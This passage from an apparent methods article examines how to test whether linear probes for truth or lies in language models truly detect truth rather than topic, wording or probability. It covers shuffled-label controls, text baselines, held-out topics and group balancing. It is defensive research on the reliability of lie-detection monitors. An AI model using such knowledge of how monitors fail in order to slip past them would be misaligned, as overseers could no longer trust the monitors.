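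One group of statements used invented names, and another came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Across 21 models, the median share of true statements that changed to "not true" stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. Invented names often moved the boundary more than fiction did, though the order varied between datasets. The contrast is clearer in the abstract of the paper's first version, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, where unfamiliar statements cause the largest shifts and fictional ones form more coherent clusters.

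The city data also has more statements with invented names (1,752) than fictional ones (700), so relabelling the statements with invented names changes more of the training labels. The higher share of "true" labels can't explain the rejections, since on its own it should make a probe accept more statements, so the probe's direction must have changed as well.

Dies and colleagues ran a parallel test without a probe, in which they put 100 of the "neither" statements before a question about a true one. The models then stopped calling true statements true much more often. For cities, the median rate was 51% or 53% with invented names, depending on the group, and 27% with fiction. Both contexts had 100 statements, so the number of statements doesn't explain that difference. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because relabelling changes only the probe, while the added text changes what the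 model reads. Some models may also have switched to the option "neither true nor false" because they had just read 100 statements that fit it.

When lies are rare, a probe needs a very low error rate to be useful, and even a shift of a few per cent in its classifications is large compared with that rate. If a user has set the threshold to flag 1% of true statements, a labelling choice that makes the probe flag another 2% of them triples the number of false alarms.

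## Controls that test for several confounds at once

Negated sentences, improbable truths and disobedient answers each test a probe for one confound that researchers already suspected. More general controls require researchers to anticipate less. They can show how much of a probe's score is possible without any signal of truth, but they don't identify the feature the probe has learned.

### Shuffled labels

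The quickest version leaves the probe unchanged and shuffles only the labels of the test statements. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how high the AUROC can get by chance. Bhandari and colleagues ran this test on all their scores. It was easy to pass, since an ordinary correctness probe did so on PopQA with an AUROC of only 0.54.

Shuffling the training labels too and refitting the probe tests the whole procedure. If the refitted probe beats chance on held-out data, something has gone wrong, such as choosing the layer by its test score. The score with shuffled labels may also differ from nominal chance. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a probe to sort conversations into five types. Chance was 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29.

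Shuffling all the labels together doesn't reveal confounds, because it breaks the link between the confounds and the labels. In the invented set of city and translation statements, a probe with 92% accuracy would look excellent compared with the 50% scored by a probe trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling within each topic is a better control because it keeps cities 90% true and translations 10% true. A probe refitted to those labels can still reach 90% by detecting the topic, so the original probe's advantage shrinks to two points.

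Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a shuffle of this kind. Their probe takes an activation from a model's written reasoning and predicts whether copying it into a prompt that requires an immediate answer would make that answer correct. Copying works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and refitted the probe. The control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.55 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.84 for the real ones, so position explains little of the score. But a shuffle within groups controls only for whatever defines the groups. This one also breaks the link between the outcome and the question, so a probe that only detected easy questions would beat the control too.

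### Control tasks

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words by part of speech. For their control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

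| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer adds almost nothing to accuracy on the real task but makes the probe much better at memorising. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced memorisation, but dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably do so.

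For city statements, the equivalent is a random label for each city, shared by all statements about it. This control is informative only if the same cities appear in training and testing. If each city appears in only one of the two sets, memorising the labels doesn't help, and every probe should score about 50%.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's score on the real task is worthless. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which is little evidence about the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74% on the control, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain random labels. An activation that identifies a word also determines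 that word's random tag, so a probe can read the tag without storing much itself.

### A classifier that sees only the text

A text-only baseline uses the same labels and split as the probe, but its input is the words of each statement instead of the model's activations. A common way to encode the words is TF-IDF, which counts them and gives rare ones more weight. If the baseline does nearly as well as the probe, the probe's score is poor evidence that the model represents truth.

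Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, applied this idea to 22 methods for detecting false answers, on six datasets. On the four datasets that put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt, a simple measure of word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer reached AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.98, the highest on HaluEval. On the other two, where models wrote their answers freely, it scored about 0.50. They flag any method whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the word-overlap baseline. The rule is sensible as a warning, though a method can match the baseline's score without relying on word overlap.

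The overlap measure requires the reference answer, so it suits prompts that already contain it. For a truth probe, training a text classifier on the statements is better, because a single overlap score can miss cues such as length or hedging.

A word-count classifier can miss some confounds. In Marks and Tegmark's city data, neither the city nor the country alone predicts truth, so word counts should be at chance on new cities. Yet the log probability of the same sentences separates true from false almost perfectly. A low text baseline therefore doesn't rule out association or probability as confounds, and log probability is worth reporting in a separate row. Success by a very strong text baseline, such as a fine-tuned language model, wouldn't show that the data contain a superficial cue, because the model may encode facts such as where Baghdad is.

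Mendi and Bent's main probe, which predicts whether an assistant will speak up in a group conversation, shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a score. Before the assistant had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, which could suggest that the decision was already partly settled. But TF-IDF on the conversation text reached 0.631, and the difference between the two scores is well within the error. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, which the conversation text can't explain.

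### Whole topics held out

Holding out a whole topic tests whether a probe depends on features specific to its training topics. Researchers train the probe on all topics but one, test it on the remaining topic, and repeat this for each topic. They must choose the layer using only the training topics, preferably by how well probes transfer between them, because a high score on familiar statements doesn't guarantee transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* showed this for negations.

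Results from different tests should be reported separately, because an average can hide large differences between them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on source documents, and tested them on HaluEval. The probes read the activations of a model that was shown another model's text. AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, so the same explanation doesn't apply to the lower summary scores.

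The choice of held-out set matters too. Bhandari and colleagues compressed one model's activations to the 64 directions along which they varied most. A retrained probe kept 95% of its advantage over chance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA, so holding out HaluEval alone would have made the compression seem harmless.

This control misses any confound that all the topics share. If every statement is affirmative, association predicts truth in the held-out topic as well as in the others. If the researchers generated all the false statements with the same model, that model's style will carry over too.

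### The worst group beside the average

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, group data by both label and spurious feature, then report the highest error rate in any group. In the city and translation set, a topic detector is 90% accurate on average but 0% accurate on its worst group, because it labels all 10 false city statements true and all 10 true translations false.

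A poor worst group may need only a different threshold, so the AUROC within each topic belongs beside it.

Worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a probe's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 80% with 10 test statements per group and about 87% with 100. Reports of worst-group accuracy should therefore give the size of each group. The measure also covers only the groups that researchers thought to define.

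### Balancing every group

Balancing the groups in the training data removes a cue instead of just detecting it. The 200 invented statements fall into four cells, and the table shows what each method does to them.

| Method | True, city | False, city | True, translation | False, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Equal numbers of true and false overall | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
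| Undersampling every cell | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reweighting (effective numbers) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Class balancing does not change this set. In other datasets, undersampling the larger class can make things worse, since it may shrink an already rare group. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (*The Group Robustness is in the Details*, 2024) saw this with photographs of birds, where land birds were the larger class but few were shown in front of water.

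Undersampling every cell removes the topic cue but leaves only 40 of the 200 statements. Reweighting keeps all 200 and multiplies each statement's loss by one over its cell's share of the data, here 1/0.45 = 2.2 for the common cells and 1/0.05 = 20 for the rare ones.

For a difference-of-means probe, reweighting amounts to averaging the two topic means within each class before subtracting. In the units of the earlier noise formula, the variance is

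½ (1/90 + 1/10) = 0.056

compared with 0.10 after undersampling. Both methods remove the topic cue, and reweighting is less noisy.

With logistic regression, weighting the training statements may not stop the probe from using topic. Once the probe fits those statements perfectly, its loss can approach zero whatever their weights are, so it can use topic for the 180 common statements and memorise the 20 exceptions.

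Sagawa and colleagues showed this on the bird photographs using logistic regression on features from a frozen image network, a set-up much like a probe. They reweighted the loss for every model. With 90 features, the worst-group test error was 26.6%. For models large enough to fit the training data perfectly, it was at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. On photographs of faces, where hair colour correlated with gender, worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60% as the network grew. Simulations suggested that the harm occurs only when the common groups are much larger than the rare ones and the spurious feature is clearer than the real one.

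Undersampling the common groups worked much better for these large models. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data had about the same average and worst-group performance as a small model trained on all of it. Stronger regularisation also improved performance on the worst group. So for a logistic probe, it makes sense to reweight only if the regularisation penalty is strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, and to undersample otherwise.

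Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give a reason to expect that balancing the probe's data can be enough. They froze trained networks and refitted only the final linear layer on new data. Accuracy on the worst-performing group improved much more when the new data had better group balance than when the balance was unchanged, so the frozen features must already have contained the information needed to classify the rare groups. However, their networks had already been trained on the same task as the final layer, whereas a language model hasn't been trained on the truth probe's task.

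Balancing every combination of features soon becomes impossible as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features, including truth, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so ten statements per cell would require 10,240 statements even if they were spread evenly, which they rarely are. If half of the statements are true and each of the other nine features is present in 20% of them independently, the rarest cells each receive about one statement in four million, so undersampling every cell to the size of the smallest would leave no statements.

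Balancing truth against the nine other features one at a time needs only nine tables of four cells, but leaves their combinations unbalanced.

### Training on many datasets

Varied training data might weaken even unlisted confounds, if those confounds differ between datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained probes on 41 of them and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds of task: short answers, summaries and sentence completion. The table gives accuracies on Llama-2-7b-chat.

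| Probe | TruthfulQA only, tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA only, tested on the eight | 41 datasets, tested on the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% | 54% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 77% | 51% | 70% |

The single-dataset probes lost more than 25 points, and training on varied data recovered over half of that loss. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800.

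The training and test tasks may still share a difference in style that a probe could use, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for TriviaQA and several other datasets, while the true ones came from the original data. When Liu and colleagues included the test datasets in training, logistic regression reached 90% and 96% on the two sets of summaries, compared with 64% and 81% without them, so those sets seem to contain strong cues of their own. A text-only baseline would help show how much of the transfer is due to style.

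The 2024 blog post that compared about 1,500 probes had reported more favourable results for single datasets. Its best probe, a difference-of-means probe trained on a topic-classification dataset, recovered about 93% of the achievable accuracy on average. But the 18 datasets clustered by source paper, and probes transferred better within a cluster. Datasets from one paper share a prompt format as well as a subject, so the clusters could reflect either.

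Later papers disagree about what failed transfer means. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among sets of factual questions but not to more specialised tasks, and concluded that each kind of task has its own truth direction. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found cosines of at most 0.154 between the difference-of-means directions of different datasets, and values about seven times higher within a dataset. It interprets this as evidence that different kinds of error have different directions, rather than that the datasets have different artefacts. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because examples from one dataset share their template and labelling rules as well as their kind of error.

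Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer between domains doesn't show that the domains have separate truth directions. In their tests, a probe trained on statements by a "dishonest person" scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, and probes trained on ordinary truths did poorly on sycophantic lies. But their joint probe, trained on all the domains, showed that a general direction existed and that the narrower training had missed it. After removing the general directions, they also found directions that worked in only one domain, so both kinds seem to exist in the same model.

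The joint probe had seen every domain in training, so its scores don't predict how it would do on a new kind of lie. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes on datasets held out of training. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, while probes trained on those datasets did much better. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the score for all five instruction-tuned models, with gains of 23 to 42 points for three of them on science and common-sense questions. I think this is the best evidence for varying the training data, though it covers only question answering.

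### A test plan for one new probe

Suppose a team has 4,000 affirmative statements, 1,000 each about cities, translations, companies and medicines. Half are true, and a logistic probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on a randomly chosen fifth held out from training. The results below are invented, but each step checks for a fault that occurred in a real case.

1. **Count before fitting.** The team tabulates truth against topic, sentence type and source. Company statements turn out to be 80% true and medicine statements 20% true, so topic alone gives an AUROC of 0.725. Equalising true and false within each topic leaves 2,800 statements.
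2. **Check the split.** The team keeps all statements about one entity on the same side, then runs the analysis on entity and country codes alone. A score well below 50% reveals a misleading split. A score above 50% means that names still predict truth.
3. **Measure the floors.** Word counts reach an AUROC of 0.60, which points to a difference in wording. Log probability reaches 0.96, so the probe's 0.95 is not yet evidence of anything beyond probable text.
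4. **Shuffle the labels within topics and refit.** The score should now be about 0.5. A result of 0.58 over many shuffles would reveal a leak, such as a layer chosen on the test data.
5. **Report every topic and class.** On company statements the AUROC is 0.94, but the probe accepts only 60% of the true ones. The threshold is wrong for that topic.
6. **Hold out each topic in turn.** A fall to 0.65 on medicines reveals a direction that depends on the other topics, and calls for more varied training data.
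7. **Reverse the suspected cues.** The team tests negated statements, improbable truths and true answers that break an instruction. An AUROC of 0.20 on negations reveals reliance on association. Adding negated statements to the training data creates new cells, so the team starts again from the first step.
8. **Set the threshold on data from the intended use, then test once on a set kept aside until now.** Too many false alarms despite a high AUROC would mean that honest answers in use score differently from the calibration data. The final set should match the intended use in form as well as subject. Mendi and Bent trained a probe on three-line excerpts, with a text baseline, shuffled labels and careful layer selection, and it still performed near chance on full conversations.
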